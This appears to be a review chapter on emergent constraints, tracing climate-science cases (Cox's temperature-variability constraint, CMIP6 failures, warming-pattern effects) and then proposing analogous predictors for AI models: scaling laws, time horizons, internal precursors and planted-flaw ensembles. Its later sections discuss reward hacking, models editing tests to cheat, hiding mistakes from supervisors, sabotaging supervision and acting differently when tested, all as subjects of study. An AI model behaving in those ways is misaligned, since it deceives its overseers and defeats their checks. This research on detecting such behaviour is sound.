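Hall and Qu had expected models to converge once developers corrected the seasonal errors, but the ensemble as a whole has not converged. Thackeray and colleagues found that many models had improved, but a few poor ones kept the spread in the seasonal feedback about as wide as in CMIP5. The constraint can reveal an error in how a model simulates snow, but developers still have to find the cause. Hall and Qu had identified a possible cause, since the strength of the feedback seemed to depend on how reflective each model assumed deep snow to be.

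The snow constraint probably works so well because the observed quantity (x) and the predicted one (y) are almost the same thing. Snow responds to warmth so quickly that it hardly matters whether the warmth comes from the season or from carbon dioxide. But the constraint is of limited use because snow contributes little to the disagreement among models about climate sensitivity. Clouds contribute far more, and their seasonal changes are not as close a guide to their response to long-term warming.

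### Climate sensitivity from year-to-year temperature

Cox, Huntingford and Williamson (2018) tried to constrain climate sensitivity itself in *Emergent constraint on equilibrium climate sensitivity from global temperature variability*. They reasoned that a planet that warms a lot when carbon dioxide doubles must be slow to shed extra heat, so random weather should also push its temperature further from average, and for longer.

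They started from a model of the climate as a single box:

C dT/dt = Q(t) − λT

T is the departure of global temperature from normal, C is the heat capacity of the box, and Q is the forcing, or extra heat flowing in. λ is the extra heat that escapes to space per degree of warming. (It is positive here, but the feedback parameter in the earlier formula for twentieth-century warming had the opposite sign.) If doubling carbon dioxide adds a constant forcing Q₂, the box warms until λT equals Q₂, so ECS = Q₂/λ.

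To find λ from temperature records, suppose that weather supplies random forcing with standard deviation σ. The variance of annual temperature is then

σ_T² = σ² / (2λC)

and the correlation between one year's temperature and the next is α = e^(−λ/C), with time in years. Both quantities depend on the unknown heat capacity as well as on λ. Cox and colleagues combined them so that the heat capacity would cancel:

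Ψ = σ_T / √(−ln α)

Since −ln α = λ/C, this comes to Ψ = σ/(√2 λ). Substituting for λ in ECS = Q₂/λ gives

ECS = √2 (Q₂/σ) Ψ

If Q₂ and σ are about the same in every model, a graph of ECS against Ψ should be a straight line. Scientists can calculate Ψ from a temperature record alone, and they have one for the real Earth.

Cox and colleagues calculated Ψ for 16 CMIP5 models over 1880–2016. They used one model per centre to avoid counting near-copies twice, and removed the long-term warming by subtracting a straight-line trend within a moving 55-year window. The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.77. Using Ψ from the observed record, they estimated ECS at 2.8 ± 0.6 °C (66% probability range). The IPCC's range at the time was 1.5 to 4.5 °C.

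Critics responded within the year. Po-Chedley and colleagues argued in *Climate constraint reflects forced signal* (2018) that the result depended on the choice of models and that Ψ mostly measured the response to greenhouse gases and other outside influences rather than random variability. Others doubted that a one-box model was enough, because the deep ocean takes centuries to warm.

Cox's group accepted that subtracting a trend did not remove all the outside influences, but replied that the remaining ones would help if all the models received the same ones, because a more sensitive model would respond more strongly and so have a larger Ψ. They also showed that a model with a second box for the deep ocean still gives a nearly straight line, since Ψ depends mainly on changes over a few years. These are reasonable answers, though the first means that the constraint works partly for a reason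 that isn't in the derivation.

### What changed in the next generation of models

The relationship was much weaker in CMIP6. To learn why, the three researchers who proposed the constraint and one new colleague recalculated it for 1880–2005 with 15 CMIP5 models and 33 CMIP6 models in *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* (Williamson, Cox and colleagues, 2024). The correlation between Ψ and ECS was 0.66 in CMIP5 and 0.31 in CMIP6. By the rule above, even a perfect measurement of Ψ would leave 95% of the CMIP6 models' spread in ECS.

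The derivation makes three assumptions that could have failed: that one box describes the climate well enough over a few years, that subtracting the trend isolates the random variability well enough, and that Q₂ and σ do not vary with ECS. They concluded that the first two held about as well in CMIP6 as in CMIP5. Q₂ had almost no correlation with ECS in either generation, but the correlation between σ and ECS went from −0.09 in CMIP5 to −0.58 in CMIP6.

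In the formula, doubling a model's climate sensitivity halves λ, which should double Ψ. But if the more sensitive model also has half as much random forcing, Ψ stays the same, and the temperature record no longer distinguishes the two models. A similar offset allowed climate models with different sensitivities to match twentieth-century warming, because the more sensitive models had weaker forcing.

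Williamson and colleagues then divided Ψ by σ, and a strong relationship with ECS reappeared in both generations of models. However, nobody knows how to measure σ on the real Earth. Williamson and colleagues report that they could not produce a usable constraint from CMIP6.

The diagnosis is also partly circular. To calculate σ for a climate model, Williamson and colleagues rearranged the formula for σ_T² and inserted values of λ and C fitted to that model's response to a quadrupling of carbon dioxide. Sensitive models have a small λ. So if σ_T doesn't rise with sensitivity, the calculated σ will tend to fall as sensitivity rises, and a correlation like −0.58 partly reflects the original failure. Dividing Ψ by σ also brings λ back into the predictor, which helps it predict ECS.

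The group's simulations are somewhat reassuring. The group built a one-box imitation of each climate model and ran the imitations with random forcing. With each model's own σ, the imitations reproduced the weak CMIP6 correlation reasonably well. The correlation was much stronger than in the real CMIP6 models when all the imitations used the same σ. So if the one-box theory is roughly right, differences in σ are enough to explain the weakening. The cause of those differences is still unknown, but Williamson and colleagues suspect that fast cloud feedbacks, which vary more among CMIP6 models, are influencing the fitted values.

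The episode is still a good reason to derive a constraint before testing it. Because the group had a derivation, they could check its assumptions one at a time and say what someone would have to measure to repair the constraint. Without it, they would have known little more than that the correlation had weakened.

They also showed how much chance can affect the correlation in a small ensemble. Many centres run the same model several times from slightly different starting points, so the group picked runs at random and recalculated the correlation 1,000 times. For the same 15 CMIP5 models, it was occasionally as low as 0.14 or as high as 0.82.

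### The wider record

Two studies have checked emergent constraints on climate sensitivity in bulk. The earlier one, by Caldwell, Zelinka and Klein (2017), in *Evaluating Emergent Constraints on Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity*, examined 19 of them. The study's main test was whether each constraint worked for the reason its authors had given. Climate sensitivity depends on several feedbacks, and the correlation between a predictor X and ECS splits exactly into a contribution from each:

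corr(X, ECS) = Σⱼ [σ(Tⱼ)/σ(ECS)] corr(X, Tⱼ)

Tⱼ is the part of ECS that comes from feedback j (or from the forcing), and σ( ) is the standard deviation across models. If a constraint is said to work through low clouds, most of its correlation should come from the clouds' effect on sunlight.

Four of the 19 constraints passed all the tests. Six were not credible, because their correlations came from the wrong feedbacks or did not persist in another ensemble. Three were ambiguous, including the one from Cox and colleagues, whose explanation does not refer to any particular feedback. The other six had no explanation clear enough to test.

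Caldwell and colleagues also tested five of the older constraints against models that had not been used to find them. Four lost their correlation with ECS. One of these used the seasonal swing in temperature, on the theory that a planet that responds strongly to the seasons will also respond strongly to carbon dioxide. Its correlation with ECS was 0.4 in the first CMIP ensemble, −0.36 in the third and 0.35 in the fifth.

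The only one of the five constraints that held up compares cloud cover in the tropics with cloud cover in the southern mid-latitudes. Caldwell and colleagues called the reasoning behind it dubious and put it among the constraints without a testable explanation.

Schlund and colleagues then used CMIP6 models to test 11 published constraints that had been developed without them. The table shows their results alongside the earlier verdicts of Caldwell and colleagues. The last two columns give the share of the variance in ECS that each constraint explains.

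| What scientists measure | Verdict of Caldwell and colleagues | CMIP5 | CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response of low tropical clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | Credible | 38% | 12% |
| Seasonal response of low-cloud cover to sea temperature | Credible | 5% | 62% |
| Large-scale mixing in the lower tropical atmosphere | Credible | 28% | 3% |
| Small-scale mixing in the same region | Not credible | 13% | 12% |
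| Sum of the two kinds of mixing | Not credible | 41% | 16% |
| Year-to-year temperature variability (Cox and colleagues) | Ambiguous | 31% | 1% |
| Southern edge of the tropical circulation | Ambiguous | 18% | under 1% |
| Tropical cloud cover compared with southern mid-latitudes | No testable explanation | 38% | 18% |
| Errors in the tropical humidity profile | No testable explanation | 8% | 5%, with the slope reversed |
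| Excess rain over the south-eastern Pacific | No testable explanation | 33% | under 1% |
| Humidity north and south of the equator in the Pacific | Not examined | 24% | 6% |

Eight of the 11 relationships were statistically significant in CMIP5, but only five were in CMIP6. Significant here means that a correlation that strong would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Schlund and colleagues point out that five is still far more than chance would produce. Some of the constraints therefore do contain information, but much less than the original papers suggested.

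The constrained ranges for climate sensitivity were 51% wider on average in CMIP6 than in CMIP5. Much of this probably reflects disagreement among the models, because their range of sensitivities grew by nearly half, from 2.1–4.7 °C to 1.8–5.6 °C. But a constraint is supposed to remove that disagreement. The best estimates also rose by an average of 12%, although the measurements of the real Earth were the same, so the results depended on which models the researchers used to fit each constraint.

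A good physical explanation did not reliably predict which constraints would survive. Of the three that Caldwell and colleagues had found credible, one nearly vanished, one weakened and one became the strongest of all. Both mixing constraints they had rejected remained significant. This is weak evidence against physical explanations, because there are so few cases and some of the constraints overlap. But it suggests that a plausible mechanism and a successful test on new models are separate kinds of support, and that a constraint needs both.

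Schlund and colleagues think changes in the models are the main reason for the decline. In CMIP5, most of the disagreement about clouds came from low clouds over subtropical oceans, and most of the constraints measured something related to them. In the high-sensitivity CMIP6 models, clouds over the Southern Ocean matter more. A constraint may therefore still be accurate for subtropical clouds but be of little use for estimating total warming. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating such a constraint as evidence about the process it measures rather than about climate sensitivity as a whole.

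A constraint can also stop being useful because the models have improved. Simpson and colleagues retested three constraints on winds and rainfall. The first, which relates the southern jet stream's present latitude to how far it will shift, held and still narrowed the projections. The second, which uses large stationary waves in the atmosphere to predict changes in winds over North America, also held, but CMIP6 models simulated the waves so much better that there were few bad models left to rule out. The third, which linked California's future rainfall to the present influence of El Niño, failed.

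### Chance, shared code and tuning

A climate model produces thousands of quantities that a researcher could compare with climate sensitivity. If a researcher tries n unrelated quantities, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 23% for five quantities and 99% for a hundred. This kind of search is called data mining. Caldwell and colleagues note that a whole research community can do it by accident if people publish the strong correlations they notice and leave out the weak ones.

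The standard significance test assumes that each model is an independent piece of evidence. It calculates

t = r √[(M − 2)/(1 − r²)]

and compares t with the values that chance would produce. With 16 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.50 to be significant at the 5% level. But modelling centres borrow code from one another, and some submit several versions of one model. Caldwell and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter to a half of the CMIP5 models in one analysis were functionally redundant. If only eight of the 16 models were really independent, the threshold would rise to about 0.71.

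A new generation of climate models also inherits code from the previous one. Simpson and colleagues matched 22 CMIP6 models with predecessors in CMIP5. If a constraint holds in both generations, some of the agreement may come from this shared code. A failure despite the shared code is stronger evidence against the constraint than a failure in unrelated models would be.

The choice of models can matter as much as their number. The seasonal low-cloud constraint explained 38% of the variance with nearly the same CMIP5 models as in the original paper, but only 5% when Schlund and colleagues added 11 more CMIP5 models. When Caldwell and colleagues included some models they had first excluded for a technical reason, one constraint's correlation went from −0.63 to −0.29 and another's from 0.05 to 0.38.

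Tuning can create a pattern across models that does not exist in nature. One constraint related climate sensitivity to the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation over the southern hemisphere. The original paper attributed the relationship to clouds over the Southern Ocean, but later work found that much of it came from subtropical clouds. The two regions seem to be connected because developers tune the planet's total reflectivity, so a model with too little cloud in one place ends up with too much in another. The correlation in the older ensemble reflected how developers had tuned their models, and it was negligible in CMIP5.

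### An error that every model shares

Testing a constraint on new models can reveal a chance correlation but not an error that the old and new models share. Such an error affected one of the most trusted constraints on climate sensitivity.

One emergent constraint estimates equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) from the rate of global warming since the 1970s. It has a simple physical basis, since a more sensitive planet should warm faster as greenhouse gases increase, and it gave similar results in two generations of climate models, CMIP5 and CMIP6. Armour, Proistosescu and colleagues (2024), in *Sea-surface temperature pattern effects have slowed global warming*, reproduced it with 59 models from both generations. The correlation between warming over 1981–2014 and ECS was 0.68. The observed warming rate of 0.18 °C per decade implied an ECS of 2.7 °C, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 3.9 °C. Earlier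 results like this were a main reason the IPCC lowered its upper limits for climate sensitivity in 2021.

The observed pattern of warming is a problem because it differed from the one the models simulated. Over this period the eastern Pacific and the Southern Ocean cooled, while the models generally simulated somewhat enhanced warming in the eastern tropical Pacific and at high latitudes. Warming in these regions sets off feedbacks that amplify it, so as long as they stay cool, the whole planet warms more slowly than its long-run sensitivity would suggest.

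Armour and colleagues measured the effect by calculating an *effective* climate sensitivity for 1981–2014. This is the long-run warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause if the feedbacks of those years continued indefinitely. In the eight models with enough data, simulations with an effective sensitivity near 2 °C tended to warm at the observed rate, and those with higher values warmed too fast. When the atmosphere parts of these models used observed sea temperatures instead of simulated ones, even the models with a high ECS had a low effective sensitivity, consistent with the observed warming.

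In the models, effective and long-run sensitivity are similar because the recent and eventual patterns of warming are similar. On the real Earth the two sensitivities may be quite different, so the Earth could have warmed as slowly as it did even if its climate sensitivity is high. Armour and colleagues conclude that scientists can learn very little about climate sensitivity from recent warming, and that constraints based on it are biased low. They checked this by pushing one model closer to the observed pattern, either by steering its winds or by adding meltwater around Antarctica. Both methods supported the conclusion.

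None of the error formulas would have revealed the problem, because they estimate uncertainty from how far the models scatter around the line. If every model is wrong in the same direction, the real Earth lies off the line and the scatter stays small. A larger ensemble would only have made the estimate look more precise. Researchers found the error through a process-level check, comparing the simulated map of warming with observations. The check showed that one reason for thinking climate sensitivity is low was weaker than it had seemed, but not that sensitivity is high.

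Agreement among several constraints deserves the same caution. The four that Caldwell and colleagues found credible all pointed to a relatively high climate sensitivity, but all four concerned low clouds in the tropics and two relied on the same mechanism, so they could easily share a mistake. The broader question of how far separate kinds of evidence can support one another arises in combined estimates of climate sensitivity, which draw on much more than emergent constraints.

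### Controlling-factor analysis

In *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025) argue that the usual method relies too heavily on a single fitted line. In their view, it connects past to future indirectly, reduces a complicated system to one number, and encourages researchers to search until they find a correlation. They propose controlling-factor analysis, in which researchers learn how a quantity depends on surrounding conditions and then check whether the same dependence holds in a warmer climate.

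Suppose the quantity y is the effect of clouds on the planet's heat balance, and X is a set of conditions thought to control it, such as sea temperature. The analysis has four steps:

1. **Learn from the past.** For each climate model, fit a function y(t) ≈ f(X(t)) to month-by-month data from its simulation of recent decades. Fit another function, f_obs, to observations of the real Earth.
2. **Test on the past.** Check that each function predicts months that were left out of the fitting.
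3. **Test on the future.** Give each model's function the changes in X from that model's own simulation of a much warmer world, and compare the prediction with the change in y that the model simulates.
4. **Constrain.** If the functions pass, combine f_obs with each model's changes in X. Add the prediction errors from step 3 to the uncertainty of the result.

An emergent constraint has only one data point per model, so a few dozen at most. Here the researchers fit each function to hundreds of months of data, without using the models' future behaviour. Step 3 is therefore a real test for every model, and a chance correlation is unlikely to pass it in dozens of models.

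Nowack and Paulo Ceppi had already tried the method on clouds. They predicted the clouds' effect at each place from surface temperature and the stability of the lower atmosphere over a surrounding region of 105° of longitude by 55° of latitude. They used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that handles many overlapping inputs by keeping its coefficients small. Across 52 models, the correlation between the predicted and simulated global cloud feedback was 0.87. That leaves about half of the spread among the models unexplained, compared with about two-thirds for the original constraint from Cox and colleagues.

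A second example shows that the function has to have the right shape. For water vapour in the stratosphere, a linear function fitted to the past increasingly underestimated the large changes that models simulated under quadrupled carbon dioxide. Air can hold roughly exponentially more water vapour as it warms, so Nowack's group predicted the logarithm of the concentration instead, and the predictions then agreed well with the simulations. Without this physical knowledge, the test in step 3 would still have caught the linear function's error.

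Both examples come from one of the method's advocates, and any failures have had less time to appear than those of emergent constraints. People still have to choose the controlling factors. They can also mistake a correlation for a causal relationship if an unnoticed condition influences both X and y and then changes as the climate warms.

Nowack and Watson-Parris acknowledge a larger limitation. The method uses observations to correct the modelled response of clouds to their surroundings, but it takes the future surroundings from the climate models. If all the models lack some mechanism, step 3 will not reveal it, because the same models supply the test. The cloud example depends most on the pattern of surface temperature, and Armour and colleagues found that the models had got that pattern wrong over recent decades. A correct f_obs could therefore still give a wrong answer if the models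 are also wrong about the future pattern.

They suggest two partial remedies. Modelling centres could agree not to tune their models to anything observed after 2005, which would leave about two decades of observations for a fair test. Researchers could also apply f_obs to different future conditions, taken from a simulation that includes a suspected missing mechanism, and see how much the estimate changes.

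## Patterns across AI models as a basis for prediction

Developers release new language models every few months and would like to know how the next one will behave before they train it. Climate scientists hope emergent constraints will help them estimate climate sensitivity. AI developers could similarly use a quantity measured on existing models if it predicted dangerous behaviour in later ones. Researchers have found several patterns across AI models that predict quite well, but most concern what models can do. Only a few concern whether models will behave safely, and the evidence for those is weaker.

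### What an emergent constraint for AI would need

Suppose researchers want to use how often a coding model cheats by editing the tests that check its program (x) to predict how often a later, more capable model will hide mistakes from its supervisors (y). To fit a line, they need x and y for a set of models. Climate scientists can always get both numbers, because every climate model can simulate the year 2100. Nobody can run a language model forward to see how its successors will behave, so values of y have to come from models that already show the behaviour. If no model shows it, researchers can't fit a line unless they build models that do.

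The mixed record of climate constraints suggests four demands to make of any candidate:

- a mechanism that explains why x predicts y;
- a test on models that played no part in finding the relationship, ideally with the prediction published beforehand;
- models independent enough that each one adds evidence;
- an observable that developers have not trained on.

The last demand matters because, as Nowack and Watson-Parris point out, climate modellers can adjust x to match observations with no guarantee that y improves. An AI developer could likewise train a model to leave the tests alone, and x would fall to zero whether or not the model had become more honest. A good mechanism helps because it identifies a shared cause of x and y. Researchers can then change that cause in a model and check whether both respond.

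### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law predicts a model's error from the computing power used to train it. Each family of models follows its own curve, though, and usually has only three to five sizes, too few for a reliable fit. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) looked for one law that would cover many families.

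They collected scores on standard benchmarks for 77 open models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and truthfulness. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. One combination accounted for nearly 80% of the variance and three for about 97%. The three roughly correspond to general ability, reasoning and programming. If S is a model's list of scores on these components, the law has two parts:

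E ≈ σ(β·S + α), S ≈ θ log C + ν

E is the error rate on a harder task, C is training compute, and σ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. All models share β and α, while θ and ν differ between families, so families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into ability.

The formula explains how an ability can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose there is only one component, with β = −1 and α = 3. A model with S = 1 then has an error rate of 88%, one with S = 3 has 50%, and one with S = 5 has 12%. Someone who tested only the weakest and strongest models would see a jump, although S had risen steadily.

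Ruan and colleagues fitted the law to the 47 models with the least training compute and used it to predict the other 30. It worked well even for tasks that earlier researchers had considered unpredictable, such as unscrambling words, and was much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. They also used the scores of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent (a model that takes many steps to complete a task). This is limited evidence, because the test held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. A stronger test came four months after they published their fitted curves in May 2024, when the curves accurately predicted results for newer models, from a set of 20 that included some of the most capable open models of the time. Most climate constraints have done worse when tested on a new generation of models.

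Researchers have since improved the predictions, partly by no longer trying to explain them. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's later accuracy from its earlier accuracy and its errors on individual words. The network assumes no particular formula, because performance on some tasks levels off or declines as models grow. Its average error across 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-shaped scaling laws, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data.

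*Where is Physical RSI capability from?* (2026) applies the observational approach to AI systems that repeatedly try to improve their control of a robot. Ranking the systems by their average score on public tests gave the same order as ranking them by their best result on the robot tasks. There were only six systems, so there is little evidence that the two rankings would still match if a seventh were added.

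All these studies predict ability. That can matter for safety, since a developer may want to know when a model will be able to help with a cyberattack. But a safety case usually concerns one particular ability, and individual tasks are harder to forecast than averages. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites earlier work that could predict the average score on a large collection of tasks from compute, but not the scores on individual tasks. A model's tendency to deceive people is also distinct from its ability to do so, and the formula for E does not require that tendency to change with S in any regular way.

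### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. Its staff ask skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long they take. They then run each AI model on the same tasks. In METR's original method, the probability p that a model completes a task that takes a person t minutes follows

log[p/(1 − p)] = α − β log₂ t

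The model's time horizon is the task length t at which its probability of success p is 50%. A hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon and β = 0.6 has a 23% chance of success on four-hour tasks, and reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less.

METR's original plot showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

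Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that release dates play no part in the fit, so the steady doubling of horizons is an observed regularity that the method does not explain. They reanalysed METR's earlier data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 models, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate a task's difficulty for AI to the time it takes people. The curve predicted held-out results better. It was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so in this range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any more difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For longer tasks, the curve could have another flat stretch or a steep one.

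The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is because if every human time is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too, and the growth rate stays the same. An error that increased with task length would change the growth rate, and ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

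One published forecast is a rough out-of-sample test. In January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and growth at the slower average rate of 2019–2025 would have raised it to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had guessed 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too low. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the tasks.

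Horizons have been growing faster than the long-run trend, and the difference matters a lot for a safety case. A five-hour horizon would reach 16 hours after a year if it doubled every seven months, but 40 hours if it doubled every four.

The most likely reason for the change is that developers trained for it. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress had accelerated mainly on measures of programming and mathematics, areas that developers explicitly target and in which a computer can check the answers. Other kinds of work may have improved more slowly. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Still, the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

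The time a task takes humans is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in some other fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding in which human time correlated only weakly with AI success, and another study that found a similar result across a wide range of economically useful tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap may come from the extrapolation, which converts scores on a different index into METR's units.

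A time horizon measures only capability. A developer could use a short time horizon to argue that a model cannot carry out a long, harmful project unaided. That argument stops working as horizons lengthen, and the trend provides no other evidence of safety to replace it.

### Internal precursors

Measurements of a network's internals sometimes change before its behaviour does. The best-understood example comes from small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on a clock face. They soon memorise the sums in their training data but keep failing on new ones. Much later, their accuracy on new sums rises sharply, an effect called grokking.

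Barez and colleagues describe how Nanda and colleagues worked out the method a trained network used and defined a measure of how far the circuit responsible had formed. Across saved copies from earlier in training, the measure rose gradually during the long period of failure. Another group explained grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this explanation to predict two new effects, including one in which a network goes back to memorising, and experiments confirmed both. Grokking has a better-tested mechanism than any other candidate.

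Language models show something similar. In one study, attention to grammatical relations developed before scores on a grammar test rose, and suppressing that attention delayed the rise in scores. In another, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge seemed to have stalled.

Researchers usually have to study the finished mechanism before they know what to measure, so the method is hard to use for a behaviour that no model has shown yet. According to Barez and colleagues, nearly all the evidence for early warning is retrospective, and nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over to the training of large language models.

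Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on a chosen task, can help developers predict what larger models will be able to do without knowing the mechanism behind an ability. It brings out the ability in smaller models than would otherwise show it. Snell and colleagues (2024) measured how this effect depended on the amount of fine-tuning data. Using only small models, they could predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. This method might give developers useful warning of a hazardous ability, though a fourfold increase in compute is fairly small.

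### Forecasts of misbehaviour

A few studies predict behaviour that is bad in itself, such as reciting private text from the training data. In one of the earliest, Biderman and colleagues (2023) tried to forecast which passages a large model would memorise, using smaller models and partly trained copies of the large one. They argued that avoiding misses matters most, because a miss means paying for a full model that leaks the passage, while a false alarm wastes a cheap trial run.

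Another study, from 2026, examined reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from an automated grader while its answers become worse for people. It used signs available during training, such as the grader's uncertainty and a fall in the variety of the model's answers. Given one stage of training that led to reward hacking and one that did not, the method would rate the first as riskier about 82% of the time. That is good enough to decide which models to inspect first, but an alarm based on it would still miss cases or raise many false alarms.

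Internal features may be closer to an emergent constraint for safety. Barez and colleagues describe "persona" features, patterns of activity that correspond to character traits. These predict emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In related work, researchers used a written description of a trait, such as malice or a tendency to flatter, to derive a direction in the network's activity. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlated strongly with movement along that direction. The researchers could also measure the training data against the direction before fine-tuning and flag examples likely to produce the trait.

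Steering the model along the direction during fine-tuning also limited how much of the trait it acquired, which is some evidence of a mechanism. But once developers use the direction in training, it may no longer predict the trait, so they would do better to keep some directions for measurement only.

These forecasts may also be too narrow for a safety case. They mostly use one stage of a model's training to predict the next, and they concern faults that researchers could already name and measure. A developer who wants to know whether next year's model will sabotage its own supervision would have to assume that the same signs apply to a different network and a worse fault.

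### What AI models share

The table applies the four demands to the candidates.

| Candidate | Mechanism | Test on new models | Independence | Trained on? | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observational scaling laws | Plausible but general: hard tasks use the same abilities as easy ones | Passed, on later models | 77 models, but only 21 families | Often | Capability |
| Time horizons | None for the growth rate | Growth continued at a different rate | 26 models, many from the same few companies | Yes | Capability |
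| Internal precursors | Strong in small networks | Rare | Mostly repeated looks at single training runs | Usually not | Mostly capability |
| Persona features and signs of reward hacking | Partial | Within fine-tuning or later stages of training | Often variants of one model | Not necessarily | Some unsafe behaviour |

Models that share ancestry provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. With 77 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.22 to be significant at the 5% level. If each of the 21 families counted only once, the threshold would be about 0.43. Observational scaling laws probably fit well enough to remain significant at that higher threshold.

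A larger danger is that all the models share a feature that later changes. Most large language models have similar architectures, learn from much of the same public text and go through similar later stages of training. A pattern across them may depend on these similarities. The growth rate of the time-horizon trend, for example, rose as developers put more effort into training on checkable problems. A pattern in unsafe behaviour could also break when developers change how they build models, and measuring more models built the old way would give no warning.

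Models can also share a bias because one was trained on the other's output. Barez and colleagues describe subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden bias from apparently unrelated output, such as lists of numbers. Two such models would wrongly appear to be independent pieces of evidence.

It is easier to test whether developers have trained their models on an observable. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) proposes comparing scores on different benchmarks over time. If scores on one benchmark rise relative to the others after it is published, developers may have trained on its questions or on very similar ones. Researchers could run the same check on safety tests. A sudden improvement on one published test would be a reason to stop using it as a predictor.

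### Deliberately flawed models as an ensemble

Serious misbehaviour is rare in released models, so researchers could supply the missing values of y by building an ensemble of models with planted flaws, similar to the perturbed-parameter ensembles of climate science. They could then measure how well a given sign predicts each known flaw.

Existing collections are small for this purpose. AuditBench has 56 models covering 14 hidden behaviours, or about four models for each. A correlation across four models must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. Researchers could pool the behaviours, but they would have to assume that behaviours as different as a secret political loyalty and a habit of flattery produce the same kind of sign.

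They would also have to assume that planted flaws resemble natural ones, which the usual error formula does not test. Suppose 20 models have planted flaws, and their scores on some internal sign average 50 with a standard deviation of 20. A developer then measures a score of 2 on an ordinary model and uses a line fitted to the 20 models to predict how often that model will misbehave. Under the standard regression formula, this prediction is only about 13% less certain than one at the centre of the data, but that figure holds only if natural flaws lie on the same line. If planted flaws leave clearer traces than natural ones, the developer will underestimate the danger, and a larger set of planted flaws will make the wrong answer look more precise.

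The evidence on whether findings transfer between models is mixed. Snell and colleagues used fine-tuned models to predict when an ability would appear in models without that fine-tuning, so results from altered models can carry over. But they were predicting an ability, which they could check by testing larger models. A developer cannot easily check a prediction about hidden deception, because a model that hides its flaw well may look the same as one without it.

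A more convincing ensemble would let the flaws develop on their own. In what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, researchers could copy a partly trained model many times, continue training each copy with a grader that is easier or harder to exploit, and see which copies learn to cheat. Repeating each version with different random choices would help distinguish the grader's effect from chance. Copies that split late in training tend to reach closely related solutions, so they add little independent evidence.

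Before any copy cheated, the researchers could measure the sign they expected to precede cheating and publish a prediction for each copy. If the predictions were correct, they could repeat the test on another developer's models, and then on a fault that a developer had introduced by accident and discovered only after release.

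## Bounds on rare failures from sampling, internals and proof

A developer who can't predict how the next model will behave can still try to measure how often the current one fails. Testing works well for common failures but not for rare ones, because a busy service handles more requests in a day than anyone can check before release. Researchers have tried to address this by extrapolating from the riskiest test requests, using a network's internals to estimate how often it produces rare outputs, and proving limits on its error rate.

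### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a developer runs n independent tests. The chance that the model passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, so a service with a million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. The true number may be far lower, but the tests can't show that. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) point out that n tests will almost always find no failures if the probability of failure is much lower than 1 in n, whether it is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

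To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the developer would need three million clean tests. A person who graded one answer a minute, eight hours a day, would take 6,250 days to check them. An automatic grader is faster but may miss failures. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles to about 6/n.

The tests also have to be independent. A hundred requests, each reworded a hundred ways, may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests, which would give a bound of 3%. The bound covers only requests like those in the tests. It doesn't hold if attackers find new approaches, if customers start using the model for something else, or if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

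### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

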